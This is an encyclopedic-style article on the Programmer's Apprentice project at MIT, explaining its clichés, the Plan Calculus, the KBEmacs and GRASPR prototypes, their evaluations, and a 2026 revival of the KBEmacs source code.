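# The Programmer's Apprentice: Charles Rich and Richard Waters's project at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

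## The project, its people and its aims

The Programmer's Apprentice was a research project at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s. Charles Rich and Howard Shrobe started it as graduate students, and Rich and Richard Waters led it for most of that time. Its researchers wanted to build a program that would help an expert programmer as a junior colleague does, by taking on routine work, keeping track of details and pointing out mistakes. The name refers to both the project and this assistant, which the group never completed.

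The project was based on three ideas. The researchers gave up on full automation and aimed for a system that shares the work with an expert, which they called the assistant approach. They wanted the system to draw on a library of clichés, which are standard ways of doing programming tasks, each with a fixed structure and parts that vary from use to use. They stored both programs and clichés as plans, which are independent of any programming language and consist of operations joined by explicit data flow (which result goes where) and control flow (what runs when).

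### What "automatic programming" meant

A processor executes only machine code, long strings of numbers that stand for very small operations, and the first programmers wrote those numbers by hand. In the 1950s, assemblers let them write short names instead, and compilers translated whole formulas and statements, in languages such as Fortran, into machine code. People called this automatic programming, and Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, think the term was fair at the time. They say Fortran was arguably a bigger advance than anything that had followed it, because it let many more scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer. Automatic programming means having a machine produce a program from a description of what someone wants. As the tools improve, people expect that description to be shorter and vaguer, so nobody calls a compiler automatic programming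 today.

Rich and Waters describe a "cocktail party" version of automatic programming, in which a user who knows only accounting, say, writes a brief request and a system that knows only programming returns an efficient program. Such a system would deal directly with end users, work equally well in every field and need no human help. Rich and Waters thought nobody could deliver all three at once, and they classified the research of their day by which one each group gave up. Designers of very high-level languages gave up serving end users and wrote for programmers, builders of program generators for a narrow field gave up generality, and the Apprentice group gave up full automation.

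*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025), co-written by Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT, describes a goal in which people decide what to build and how to balance difficult tradeoffs, while machines do most of the routine development. Rich and Shrobe proposed a similar division of labour fifty years earlier, but gave the machine a much smaller share of the work.

### The complexity barrier

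The project began with a problem in the founders' own laboratory. Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU there, a program that took instructions in English about a small world of toy blocks. Even after several rounds of tidying, it had parts that only a few experts could safely work on. Winograd called this the complexity barrier. Rich and Shrobe (1974) took it as their starting point in *Understanding LISP Programs*, an internal working paper that set out a thesis project. LISP was the usual language of artificial intelligence research.

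They thought the trouble came from the relationships between a program's modules, not from size alone. As a program grows, the number of these relationships grows much faster than the number of modules. If a team divides up the modules, no member sees the whole program, and a single programmer who tries to see it all will fail to keep track of the interactions. Commercial practice made things worse, since programmers changed jobs often, learned only one part of each system, and were likely to introduce a new bug with every new feature.

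Rich and Shrobe considered the existing remedies inadequate. Debuggers and cross-reference tools were indispensable but had no record of what the programmer intended. Better languages would help, but programmers adopt them slowly and have old code to maintain in the meantime. Methods for proving programs correct applied only after someone had designed the program, and they required the programmer to state intentions in formal logic. Automatic programming, which Robert Balzer was then advocating, seemed unlikely to help designers of large systems in the short run.

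Rich and Waters had noticed that each of them wrote better code, and wrote it faster, with a partner who understood the program's goals. So they proposed a program with the abilities of a junior colleague. They named it Eucrates, after the sorcerer's apprentice of Greek legend, but stipulated that theirs should not overstep its abilities.

Many of their techniques came from colleagues at MIT. Winograd had already sketched a single environment that would combine an editor, a debugger and a store of programming knowledge, but he had not explained how its parts would work. They took the practice of attaching to each segment of code a statement of what it does from Brian Smith and Carl Hewitt. The idea that one segment serves a purpose for another came from Gerald Sussman's HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged other programs for a toy-block world. Ira Goldstein's MYCROFT, which debugged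 children's drawing programs, located faults using a reconstructed plan of the program.

Rich and Shrobe acknowledged in the working paper that they had written almost no code. They expected to settle the structure of the knowledge base within a month, then spend two months on recognition, which meant working out what a given piece of code does. Two years later they reported that they still lacked a good theory of how to organise a large body of programming knowledge and had not implemented the recogniser.

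### The architecture first proposed

Rich and Shrobe described the apprentice in *Initial Report on a LISP Programmer's Apprentice* (1976), a revision of their master's thesis. They published an article under the same title in 1978. To show what the apprentice was for, they wrote an imagined conversation about a hash table, which stores records so that a program can find them quickly. The program computes a number from each record's key and uses it to choose which of many short lists, called buckets, will hold the record.

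In the conversation, a programmer types a routine for inserting a record. The system reports that the routine puts the key at the wrong end of the record, because the existing lookup routine looks for it at the front. The programmer fixes this and some other slips. The system then reports a subtler fault. The routine overwrites the bucket with the single new record, so everything stored there before will be lost. To catch this fault, which no check of grammar or spelling could find, the system would need a statement of what insertion must achieve and a way to work out that this code does not achieve it. The example is fair because the founders had made these errors themselves in a similar program.

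The design that was meant to support such a conversation had four forms of knowledge and three modules to connect them.

The design started from the program text, ordinary LISP with the programmer's comments. Rich and Shrobe insisted on real code that would run on the laboratory's existing system. A surface analysis module would read this text and produce a surface plan, which groups the operations into segments and records the data flow and control flow among them but drops the variable names and the particular LISP constructs the programmer used. Only this module depended on the language, so replacing it would in principle let the system handle Fortran.

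A surface plan shows how the segments of a program are connected, and the deep plan adds purpose links that record the reasons for those connections. One segment may achieve a subgoal of another, or establish a condition that another needs before it can run. In the hash table, a purpose link would record that the program computes a number from the key to pick the right bucket.

The recognition module would derive the deep plan from the surface plan by comparing segments of the surface plan with the standard plans in the knowledge base, the library of clichés, using the programmer's comments as hints. Where it found a match, it could attach everything the library held about that cliché to the matching code. The programmer could instead describe the deep plan first and write the code afterwards. The module would still have to match the two so that the system could report any place where the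 code departed from the design.

The verification module would then test whether the deep plan met its specification. It used symbolic evaluation, which follows a program's effects on symbols that stand for arbitrary data instead of running it on particular values. It could use facts about each cliché that someone had proved in advance, so a program made mostly of clichés would need little new proof. In *KBEmacs: Where's the AI?* (1986), a retrospective on the project's main prototype, Waters adds that both recognition and verification were supposed to rest on general-purpose automated deduction, using a reasoning engine that stores theorems and methods as data so its builders can extend it by adding more. He counts automated deduction as a fourth basic idea of the project.

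Little of this existed at the time of the proposal. Waters considers only the plan representation to have been well developed by then. Rich and Shrobe had working beginnings of the surface analyser and of the deductive system used for verification, but the two programs did not yet communicate. They had no programming knowledge base and no recogniser. The lack of a recogniser was a problem because the analyser produced surface plans, the verifier needed deep plans, and the design had no other way to connect existing code to its purposes.

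No one had tried to build something that a programmer could use, either. Waters calls the proposal "weak when it comes to specifics", meaning that it gave little idea of a practical interface or of exactly what the assistant would do. His friendly criticism seems right. The English conversation was an illustration, and Waters says the group always knew that real exchanges would have to be much more restricted.

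### From proposal to project

In 1976 Waters was already working on a similar system for Fortran programs, and Rich and Shrobe thank "Dick Waters" in their report for many discussions. According to *Richard C. (Dick) Waters*, a biography on the Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories website, he received his MIT doctorate in 1978 and then spent 13 years as a research scientist at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-principal investigator of the project. In *Overview of the Programmer's Apprentice* (1979), Rich, Shrobe and Waters place their system halfway between an aid to good programming method and an automatic programming system.

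Accounts differ slightly on who began the project. In *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, Shrobe, Katz and Davis (2015) write that Rich, Shrobe and Waters began it in the early 1970s. The papers of 1974 and 1976 carry only Rich's and Shrobe's names, and Waters himself credits those two with the original proposal. Rich took a doctorate at MIT in 1980 and directed the project. He and Waters alone wrote the overviews of 1988 and 1990, but many students and staff contributed to the project. Kent Pitman, for example, built the user interface of the main prototype.

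The Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense provided the early funding through contracts with the Office of Naval Research, as both founding documents acknowledge. By 1986 Waters was also thanking the National Science Foundation and IBM.

The project's stated aim, or at least its emphasis, changed over these years. In 1976 Rich and Shrobe described their immediate goal as a system to help a competent programmer, and called it a realistic interim answer to the software problems of the day. They expected the computer to take over more of the work as techniques improved. In *The Programmer's Apprentice Project*, Rich and Waters (1987) put the theory first. Their goal was a theory of how experts do every part of their work on a program, from specifying and writing it to changing it, explaining it and checking that it is correct. They presented this research as useful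 both to artificial intelligence, as a domain for studying how to represent knowledge and reason with it, and to software engineering, where the same techniques would help to automate programming. In their 1992 survey they described the assistant as the near-term goal, because fully duplicating a human programmer's abilities would take a long time.

Because of this ordering, the group put the main prototype aside once it had demonstrated what it could and moved on to the next research question. Waters hoped somebody else would turn the ideas into a practical tool.

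The project's best-known summaries, a research overview in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in November 1988 and the book *The Programmer's Apprentice* (Addison-Wesley and ACM Press, 1990), appeared near its end. In 1991 Rich and Waters both left to become founding members of the Mitsubishi laboratory, also in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 1992 survey, written there, describes the project's goals in the past tense. Waters was the laboratory's president from 1999 to 2023. Rich continued to work on machines as collaborators, and *From the Programmer's Apprentice to Human-Robot Interaction* (Rich and Sidner, 2006) describes thirty years of continuous work on that theme. Worcester Polytechnic Institute announced Rich's appointment to its faculty in the summer of 2007 (WPI, 2007) and reported Rich's death on 3 January 2018 (WPI, 2018). Shrobe returned to the original idea at MIT. In 2015, Shrobe and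 colleagues credited the project with intellectual successes but conceded that it never produced the practical assistant.

### Which prototype took up which part

The group never built the 1970s architecture as a single system, but its members demonstrated parts of it separately. KBEmacs, the Knowledge-Based Editor in Emacs, was the working prototype for writing programs from clichés inside a standard text editor. It kept the plans and the cliché library, and added two things the proposal had lacked, a user interface and a module that turns plans back into program text. Linda Wills's GRASPR looked for clichés in existing programs. The Requirements Apprentice addressed an earlier stage of the work, helping an analyst turn a vague statement of need into a formal one. The Design Apprentice was still a proposal when Rich and Waters described it in *The Programmer's Apprentice: A Program Design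 Scenario* (1987). They intended it to take a specification and make many of the low-level design decisions itself.

| Part of the original design | Where the project took it up |
|---|---|
| Surface analysis | KBEmacs, for Lisp and later for Ada, a language used in defence software |
| Library of clichés | KBEmacs for algorithms; the Requirements Apprentice for requirements |
| Recognition | GRASPR |
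| General-purpose deduction | Cake, the reasoning system inside the Requirements Apprentice; KBEmacs did without it |
| Verification | Left out of KBEmacs; the Design Apprentice proposal included detecting contradictions and omissions in a specification |

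## Clichés and the Plan Calculus

Rich and Waters thought that programmers, like other engineers, reason about familiar combinations that have names, and seldom about single assignments and tests. When programmers recognise one of these combinations, they rely on what they already know about it. Rich (1987), in *Inspection Methods in Programming*, calls this inspection and treats it as a general method of engineering. Because inspection depends on experience, it works only for the routine parts of a program, and an assistant would need slower methods such as logical deduction for the rest. To give a machine the same ability, the group had to decide exactly what a cliché contains and then find a way to write it down.

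### What a cliché contains

Rich and Waters call the fixed structure of a cliché its skeleton and the varying parts its roles. A cliché also includes constraints on what can fill the roles. The group's standard example, simple-report, prints a list of items as a report with numbered pages. Its seven roles are the name of the output file, the title, an enumerator that produces the items one at a time, a print item that prints each one, the column headings, a closing summary, and a line limit that determines when to start a new page.

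The skeleton opens the file, prints a title page with the date, numbers the pages and closes the file at the end. It also connects the roles. Data flow carries each item from the enumerator to the print item, and control flow ensures that the summary prints only after the last item.

Simple-report has four constraints, which mostly save the programmer work. One supplies "report.txt" as the file name unless the programmer chooses another. Another computes the line limit as 66 minus the number of lines that an item and the summary take up. With two-line items and no summary, the limit is 64, and if the programmer switches to three-line items, it drops to 63. The other two set the print format and column headings to suit the type of item.

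A role can have parts. The enumerator needs data to go through, a test for the end, a way to get the current item and a way to step to the next one. The programmer can supply these separately or fill the whole role with another cliché, such as chain enumeration, which follows a chain of linked records. KBEmacs built complete programs from simple-report in this way.

Unlike a variable, which would have the same value everywhere it appears, a role in a cliché can be filled with different code at each occurrence. *Programming Cliches and Cliche Extraction* (Cyphers 1982), a revised bachelor's thesis from the group, gives the example of a cliché for averaging two numbers, which adds them and divides by two. Both numbers are occurrences of a role called "arg", and the programmer can fill them with, say, the left and right edges of a runway.

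### Why existing notations were not enough

In *Formalizing Reusable Software Components*, Rich and Waters (1983) used a varied set of clichés to compare several existing ways of storing code for reuse. They repeated the comparison in their 1992 survey. They wanted a notation that could express every kind of cliché, made clichés easy to combine, had a precise mathematical meaning, was suited to machine processing and did not depend on any one programming language.

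One small cliché, filter positive, causes problems for several of the candidates. It keeps the positive numbers in a loop and ignores the others. The code might be `if X > 0 then ... X ...`, where other clichés supply the numbers and use the ones it keeps.

A **subroutine** is a finished piece of code that other code calls by name. It suits a self-contained calculation such as adding two matrices, although in most languages of the time the programmer also had to choose one way of storing the matrices. It cannot express filter positive, an incomplete statement inside a larger loop, unless the language lets programmers pass functions and whole sequences to a subroutine. In such a language, "keep the positive ones" takes one line, and Waters later built a system that works this way.

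A **macro** is a small program that writes program text, so it can produce the fragment that filter positive needs. But because a macro can perform any computation, it is very hard to prove that it produces the right code or that two macros will work together. Macros also fail for clichés that have no particular place in the text, such as freedom from deadlock, the property that programs running at the same time never reach a state where each is waiting for another.

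A **program schema** is a template with holes for the programmer to fill. It has a more precise meaning than a macro and looks much like a cliché. The KBEmacs definition of the cliché simple-report, for example, is Ada code with role names in braces. But KBEmacs translates that code into a plan before storing it, whereas a schema remains text in one language. Schemas also cannot express filter positive in general. A schema redrawn as a flowchart is no longer tied to one language, but it still cannot express anything more.

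A **program transformation** finds code that matches a pattern, checks some conditions and replaces the code. It can express an improvement such as moving an unchanging calculation out of a loop, which is a step in building a program rather than a part of the finished one. However, transformations usually depend on the syntax of one language, and small differences in how code is written can keep a pattern from matching. Rich and Waters give an example in which a single line that computes the value of an octal (base 8) number becomes an efficient loop. This takes at least eleven rewrites, seven of which only tidy or rearrange the text so that a later pattern will match.

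A purely logical specification works well for expressing freedom from deadlock, a condition on a whole group of programs. Specifications also combine safely, because putting two together gives either their joint consequences or a contradiction. But logic is clumsy for describing the steps of an algorithm such as matrix addition, and the theorem provers of the time could turn specifications into programs only in small examples.

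The Plan Calculus combines the boxes and arrows of flowcharts with logical conditions and two-way transformations. Rich and Waters make a reasonable case for this combination, but they designed the calculus themselves, chose the clichés used to test it, and took no measurements.

### Evidence from human programmers

Elliot Soloway's group at Yale found experimental evidence that people use something like clichés. They studied "programming plans", stereotyped sequences of actions such as keeping a running total in a loop. The terminology is confusing because Soloway's plan is roughly a cliché in a programmer's memory, while the Apprentice project's plans can describe any program, stereotyped or not.

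Soloway and Kate Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, gave short Pascal programs to 139 students, 94 of them novices and 45 more advanced. The students had to fill in one blank line in each program without being told what the program was for. Each program had two versions, one that followed normal practice and one that broke a convention. For example, in the normal version of one program, the variable MAX held the largest number read so far. In the other version, MAX started at 1,000,000, so the program made sense only if it was meant to find the smallest number.

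The students completed 88% of the normal programs correctly, but only 18% of the unconventional ones. Advanced students got 61% right overall and novices 48%. So programmers seem to read code with strong expectations about what it will contain, as the Apprentice group assumed.

The experiment tests more than clichés, since some of those expectations concern conventions such as sensible names. Plans leave out variable names, so a system that worked only from plans would be unaffected by the misleading name MAX but would also get no help from a good name.

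### Boxes, ports and arrows

The Plan Calculus consists of plan diagrams, logical annotations and overlays. The diagram for absolute value is a simple example. It has a test box called "check", which tests whether a number is less than zero; an operation box called "action", which negates the number; and a join box called "end", where the two routes meet.

Values enter and leave each box through ports, and data-flow arcs connect the ports. The original number goes to all three boxes, and the result of action also goes to end. Control-flow arcs run from check to action if the number is negative, and from check straight to end if it is not. Given −7, the plan runs action, which produces 7, and end outputs 7 because control arrived from action. Given 5, the plan skips action, and end outputs 5.

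A box can contain its own diagram, and an empty box is a role. Control-flow arcs appear only where they are necessary, as in this example, where the negation must happen only for negative numbers. Two programs have the same plan if they differ only in whether they move a value with a variable, a nested expression or a subroutine call.

The diagram alone does not show why the method is correct, so the group attached statements to it in predicate calculus, a standard form of logic. Each box has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and postconditions, which will be true afterwards if the preconditions were met. For the absolute-value plan as a whole, a suitable precondition is that the input *x* is a number, and a suitable postcondition is that the output is at least zero and equals either *x* or −*x*.

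Dependency links then summarise a proof that the plan meets this specification. If *x* is less than zero, action produces −*x*, which is positive; otherwise, *x* is already at least zero. The links connect the final postcondition to the facts about check and action that support it. If someone changes check, an assistant can follow the links to see which conclusions are in doubt.

An annotated diagram is shorthand for a set of logical statements. Ordinary logic has no notion of time, but running a program changes data, so "position 4 of the array contains *d*" can be false at one moment and true at the next. A situational calculus handles this by relating each such statement to a situation, the state of the computation at one moment. In *A Formal Representation For Plans In The Programmer's Apprentice* (1981), Rich uses a situational calculus to define plans.

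In outline, an operation box becomes a statement about two situations. If the preconditions hold in the situation before the operation, the postconditions hold in the one after it. A data-flow arc becomes an equation between the value at one port and the value at another, and a control-flow arc becomes a statement about the order of situations. For absolute value, let *y* be the output of action and *z* the output of end. The diagram then says roughly the following:

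- if *x* < 0, then *y* = −*x* and *z* = *y*
- if *x* ≥ 0, then *z* = *x*

From these statements it follows that *z* = |*x*|.

### Overlays

An overlay connects two plans by listing which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Usually one plan is an implementation and the other is the specification it satisfies. Rich and Waters illustrate this with bump-and-update-as-push, which shows how a program can use an array to add an item to the front of a list.

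The specification is push, which takes an old list and an item and returns a new list whose head (first item) is that item and whose tail (everything else) is the old list. The implementation uses an array and an index. It adds one to the index (the bump) and stores the item at the new index (the update).

A further overlay, indexed-sequence-as-list, defines how to read the array as a list. The head is the item at the index, the tail is the list at the next lower index, and index 0 means an empty list. So an array containing *a*, *b*, *c* with index 3 stands for the list (*c b a*). To push *d*, the program raises the index to 4 and stores *d* there. The head is now *d*, and the tail is the list at index 3, which is still (*c b a*) because the first three positions have not changed. The new list is therefore (*d c b a*), as push requires.

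Rich and Waters say in one sentence that the index is "decremented", but this must be a slip, since they define bump as adding one. Lowering the index to 2 and storing *d* there would overwrite *b* and leave the list (*d a*).

An overlay works in both directions, unlike most transformations. A system writing a program can go from push to the array operations, and a system reading a program can find the array operations and conclude that they perform a push. The overlay also keeps both descriptions, so the system can reason about the list without losing track of the array.

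### Loops as sequences of values

Loops are harder to divide into clichés, because the code for one cliché is often in several places. Cyphers describes a program that prints every employee who lives in Boston and paid more than $50 in state tax in a given month. Its three parts read the records, select some of them and print the selected ones, but in the Lisp version, the code for reading the records affects almost every line.

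The group's solution was temporal abstraction, which means treating all the values that a loop produces over time as a single sequence. Take a loop that adds up the positive elements of the vector (3, −1, 4, −2). It splits into three operations:

1. Enumerate the vector, which gives the sequence 3, −1, 4, −2.
2. Filter the sequence, which leaves 3, 4.
3. Accumulate the sum, which gives 7.

The actual program takes one element at a time through all three operations and never stores the sequences. But someone who wants to understand or verify it can consider each operation separately. Shrobe and colleagues compare the result to a pipeline and say it makes similarities between programs easier to see.

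*A Method, Based on Plans, for Understanding How a Loop Implements a Computation* (Waters, 1977) describes how a system could find such divisions in existing code. The system starts with the test that ends the loop and keeps together everything that can affect it, which is usually a simple enumeration. It splits the rest into as many steps as it can, as long as no step sends data back to an earlier one.

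To find out how often this would work, Waters took a random sample of 44 of the 221 programs in IBM's Scientific Subroutine Package, a library of mathematical routines in Fortran. He analysed their 164 loops by hand and divided them into 476 pieces:

| Kind of piece | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enumeration, such as counting from 1 to 10 | 160 | 34% |
| Added step that does not use its own earlier results, such as multiplying two arrays element by element | 72 | 15% |
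| Added step that builds on its own earlier results, such as a running sum | 201 | 42% |
| Combination of two loops that stops when either one stops | 22 | 5% |
| Any other loop | 21 | 4% |

These categories were bound to cover everything, since the last one accepts any loop that terminates. The more informative result is that 381 of the pieces (80%) had a form that the method could describe conveniently. Another 51 (11%) were difficult, and the system would probably have needed notes from the programmer to understand them fully. The other 44 gave simple equations with no obvious solution. This is good evidence that mathematical Fortran is repetitive, but the result may not apply to less orderly code.

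Waters later turned temporal abstraction into a way of writing loops. He designed first a notation called LetS and then Series, a package for Common Lisp. In Series, the whole example above is `(collect-sum (choose-if #'plusp (scan 'vector v)))`, and the package turns it into an ordinary loop that does not store the intermediate sequences. The second edition of Guy Steele's *Common Lisp the Language* (1990) described Series in an appendix, but the language standard does not include it. Programmers now write loops in much the same style with Java's streams and Rust's iterators.

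### Combining plans, and where the notation struggles

If a programmer pastes together two fragments of code that both use a variable called TEMP, the second may overwrite a value that the first still needs. Plans avoid this problem because they have no variables. Each data-flow arc connects a specific output to a specific input, and adding another arc elsewhere does not change that connection. Waters calls this property additivity. KBEmacs could therefore put the plans for two clichés side by side, connect them, and choose variable names only when it wrote out the code.

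Plans were much less convenient for people. Waters reports that programmers found them somewhat confusing, and Cyphers calls writing them by hand "difficult, tedious, and error prone". Cyphers's solution was to let a programmer write an ordinary program containing the cliché, have the system convert it to a plan, and then remove everything that was not part of the cliché.

Some clichés also gain little from the notation. The plan for freedom from deadlock consists almost entirely of logical statements, so a system that uses it still needs a good theorem prover. And if a programmer has rearranged a loop to make it faster, its original structure may be hard to find.

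The most serious difficulty is data that several parts of a program share and can change. An arc may carry an array from one box to another, but a third part of the program with access to the same array can change its contents without any arc showing the change. If another routine replaces *b* with *x* in the array from the push example, the list changes from (*d c b a*) to (*d c x a*), although no list operation has taken place. Two plans that share data in this way can interfere with each other, despite additivity.

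Loops have the same problem. Waters concludes that a Fortran loop that sets A(K) to B(K) for each K from 1 to 10 copies B into A, which is true only if the arrays are separate. If they overlap so that A(1) is the same memory cell as B(2), the first iteration overwrites B(2) with B(1), the next copies that value into B(3), and every element of A ends up equal to B(1).

Rich's situational calculus can describe changes to overlapping data. But before a system can rely on the arcs alone, it must show that the data does not overlap, and this may depend on code in a distant part of the program. Waters (1978) avoided the issue in *Automatic Analysis of the Logical Structure of Programs* by leaving out the relationships between data structures and the operations on them.

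## Writing and recognising programs with clichés

The project's KBEmacs system combined clichés to write new programs, and its GRASPR system looked for clichés in existing programs.

### One program in two forms

KBEmacs ran on a Lisp Machine, a workstation designed for Lisp. It kept every program in two forms, as text on the screen and as a plan in memory. The programmer could edit the text in the ordinary way or change the plan by typing a command that named a cliché. KBEmacs then had to update the other form to match.

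A module called the analyzer turned text into a plan. If the programmer edited the program by hand, the analyzer worked out its data flow and control flow again and built a new plan. Another module, the coder, turned the plan back into text after every command. Since a plan has no variables, the coder had to decide where to nest one expression inside another and where to store a result under a name. *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (Shrager, Pitman and Golec, 2026) reports that the coder preferred names the programmer had already used.

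Waters thought most of the system's power came from this ability to switch between forms, since some changes are easy to make in text and others in a plan. Programmers could also ignore KBEmacs whenever it did not help. Program generators, by contrast, took over large parts of a program and left the programmer no control over them.

### Five commands and an Ada program

Waters demonstrated KBEmacs on a database of machines, called units, that a company had sold and repaired. Each unit's record leads to a chain of repair records. The task was to write an Ada program that asks for a unit and prints a report of its repairs, and it took five commands:

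| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| Define a simple-report procedure UNIT-REPAIR-REPORT. | Starts a program from the report cliché, with roles still to fill |
| Fill the enumerator with a chain-enumeration of UNITS and REPAIRS. | Adds a loop that follows one unit's chain of repairs |
| Fill the main-file-key with a query-user-for-key of UNITS. | Adds a loop that asks for a unit's key until the user enters a valid one |
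| Fill the title with ("Report of Repairs on Unit " & UNIT-KEY). | Supplies the title as a piece of Ada code |
| Remove the summary. | Deletes a role that this report does not need |

The main-file-key in the third command is a role of chain-enumeration, so it became available only after the second command.

None of the commands specifies how to print a repair. The constraints in simple-report filled in the print item and the column headings from KBEmacs's description of the database. The program prints two lines for each repair, one with the date and the defect and one with a comment, so the finished code uses the same line limit of 64 as the earlier example.

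The program is 56 lines long, and would have been longer without two existing packages that supplied many of the declarations and functions. It closes its files if something goes wrong, although the programmer never asked for this. It is also slightly wasteful because it reads the unit's record twice, first to check that the key is valid and then to find the first repair. Both clichés need the record, and KBEmacs joined them without removing the repeated step.

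Waters compared the commands with directions that someone might give a human assistant and found that they had the same content. But he had written those directions by putting the commands into freer English, so the match does not show that programmers would naturally express themselves this way. It does support his narrower point that the commands were grammatically awkward but contained no unnecessary detail.

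### From five commands to a tenfold saving

Waters argued from this example that KBEmacs could make writing a program about ten times faster. He reasoned that programmers seem to write roughly the same number of lines a day in any language, so writing a tenth as many lines should take a tenth of the time. He added that writing the code accounts for only about 10% of the work over a program's life. On his figures, KBEmacs would cut that 10% to 1%, saving 9% of the total work.

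Even this estimate is optimistic, because the rule about lines per day comes from ordinary programming languages, and a KBEmacs command may take more thought than a line of Ada. To write the third command, for example, a programmer has to know that chain-enumeration has a role called main-file-key. The estimate also leaves out the work of writing the clichés. Waters expected people to spend a lot of time on them because many programs would share them. He did not report timing anyone with and without the system.

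He also expected the programs to be more reliable. Programmers can choose the wrong algorithm, or choose the right one and make mistakes in coding it. Waters wrote that KBEmacs eliminated the second kind of mistake. That would be true only if the clichés and KBEmacs had no bugs, and his own account of the testing shows that KBEmacs had many.

### Why the group shelved it

Waters acknowledged the prototype's limits. Some operations on large programs took more than five minutes, whereas he considered two seconds acceptable. The group had not tested the system extensively, and the rate at which they found bugs showed no sign of falling. KBEmacs could handle about 90% of Lisp but only about half of Ada. Its library contained a few dozen clichés, and he thought a practical tool would need many hundreds at least.

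Well over half the work on KBEmacs went into the analyzer and the coder. The group needed both before it could try its ideas on programs of realistic size, but most of the work was ordinary engineering with little connection to artificial intelligence. Waters thought other applied AI systems had the same problem.

He believed that a new version, written from scratch mainly for speed and reliability, could overcome these limits. But KBEmacs was a large program to rewrite. A scanned copy of his article gives the program's length as "407000 lines", almost certainly because the scanning software read the comma in 40,000 as a 7. The printed source code that Shrager and colleagues transcribed comes to about 34,500 lines, which is consistent with 40,000.

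The group also had a research reason to stop work on KBEmacs. The system reasoned with special-purpose procedures, so each new kind of problem required a new procedure. Waters felt that the group had got nearly all it could from the system's few basic ideas. The group set KBEmacs aside and began work on a successor with richer plans and general-purpose deduction.

The experiments changed the group's view of what an assistant should look like. At first KBEmacs displayed plans prominently. Waters says this was probably because they were so important to its internal workings. But programmers were much happier thinking about program text, so the group changed the interface to make everything seem, as far as possible, to happen in the text. Waters does not say how many programmers tried the system.

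### Running the original code again

In October 2026 Shrager and colleagues reported that they had part of KBEmacs running again. Pitman, who had built its user interface, had kept a printout of the source code from January 1985 in four bound volumes. ChatGPT transcribed most of its 87 files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, corrected the transcription and built a compatibility layer that lets the old Lisp Machine code run in a modern version of Common Lisp. The team ran the cliché library, the analyzer, the coder and the command language, but left out the text editor, the windows and Ada support.

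Their test case was a program for finding square roots. It takes seven commands, the first of which only clears the database. The next two define a program called MYSQRT, with an input called NUM, and say that it works by successive approximation, a cliché that improves a guess until it is good enough. The last four fill in the details:

- Start with a guess of 1.
- Improve the guess by averaging it with NUM divided by the guess.
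- Stop when the square of the guess is close enough to NUM, using a cliché called equality-within-epsilon.
- Set epsilon, the largest acceptable difference, to 0.0001.

To find the square root of 2, the program starts at 1 and moves to 1.5, then to about 1.4167 and 1.4142, where it stops. The revived KBEmacs produced the same code that was recorded in 1984, and the program returned 1.4142157. Seven more commands produced a variant with an extra input, which also matched the 1984 code.

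In this example, seven commands produce only six lines of Lisp, compared with the tenfold reduction in the Ada report. That reduction depended on simple-report, a large cliché that happened to contain most of what the program needed. A programmer who already knew the method could type a short algorithm just as quickly as using the commands.

The printout begins with the results of an automatic self-test from December 1984, which ran six sequences of commands and compared the code they produced with the expected code. Three sequences passed, including the one for square roots, and three failed. A failed sequence may still have produced a working program, since the test checked only whether the code matched. Even so, a system that failed half its tests was far from ready for daily use.

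Shrager and colleagues have rerun only the square-root sequence, not the other five sequences or Waters's Ada demonstration. They also debugged the compatibility layer until this one sequence gave the right output. Their result confirms the published account of how KBEmacs turned commands into code, but it is weak evidence about how well the system handled other programs.

### Finding clichés in existing code

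KBEmacs recorded which clichés a program contained as the programmer built it, but it had no recogniser to find them in code written without KBEmacs. Wills (1992), in *Automated Program Recognition by Graph Parsing*, points out that a recogniser would let a tool like KBEmacs help maintain such code as well. This was the purpose of GRASPR.

GRASPR analyses a program somewhat as a parser analyses a sentence. An English grammar might have a rule that an article followed by a noun makes a noun phrase, and other rules that combine phrases into a sentence. Parsing means finding which rules fit. GRASPR parses a graph of the program, and each of its rules describes how smaller operations make up a cliché.

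GRASPR first turns the program into a plan, then simplifies the plan into a flow graph, in which nodes stand for operations and edges for data flow. Notes on the nodes and edges record control flow. Daniel Brotsky, another member of the group, had written a parser for such graphs, and Rudi Lutz had developed a more flexible one. Wills extended their methods to handle data structures made of several parts.

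In *Using Attributed Flow Graph Parsing to Recognize Clichés in Programs*, Wills gives a rule for equality-within-epsilon, the cliché that ends the square-root loop by testing whether two numbers are nearly equal. The program subtracts one number from the other, takes the absolute value, compares it with epsilon and branches on the result. The rule describes these steps as a small graph and requires all of them to run under the same conditions, so it would not apply if the subtraction were in one branch of an "if" statement and the comparison in another.

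Absolute value is itself a cliché, so the parser has to find it first. Once the parser has found every part, it records an instance of equality-within-epsilon, which can then become part of a larger cliché. It keeps a table of complete and partial matches and extends the partial ones as it finds more pieces. It produces a set of trees showing which clichés the program contains and how they fit together. The parser can still find clichés around code that matches no rule.

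### How well GRASPR worked

Wills tested GRASPR on two Common Lisp programs, PiSim and CST, each between 500 and 1,000 lines long. Parallel-computing researchers at MIT had written them to simulate a machine whose processors send one another messages. The largest program any earlier recogniser had handled was about 300 lines long, and most had worked on programs of a few dozen lines.

The library contained general clichés, such as operations on lists, queues and hash tables, and clichés for simulating this kind of machine. GRASPR correctly identified the main algorithm of each program, even though the code for CST's algorithm was mixed with unfamiliar code for logging and gathering statistics.

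These results do not show how well GRASPR would perform on a new program. Wills had collected the simulation clichés partly by studying these two programs and talking to their authors. She also labelled one function in each program as a cliché by hand, because GRASPR could not handle what was inside it. She says the library did not completely cover either simulation or general programming.

The running time depended heavily on the order in which the parser looked for the parts of each cliché:

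| Program | Order of search | Matches created, including partial ones | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | Fixed order, chosen by hand | 991 | 86 |
| CST | Order that follows the data flow | 1,238 | 104 |
| CST | Very loose order | 2,619 | 260 |
| PiSim | Fixed order, chosen by hand | 1,224 | 148 |
| PiSim | Order that follows the data flow | 1,389 | 187 |
| PiSim | Very loose order | 2,462 | 501 |

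Wills used results from earlier runs to choose the fixed orders, which gave them an advantage. But the data-flow order, which a program could work out automatically, was nearly as fast.

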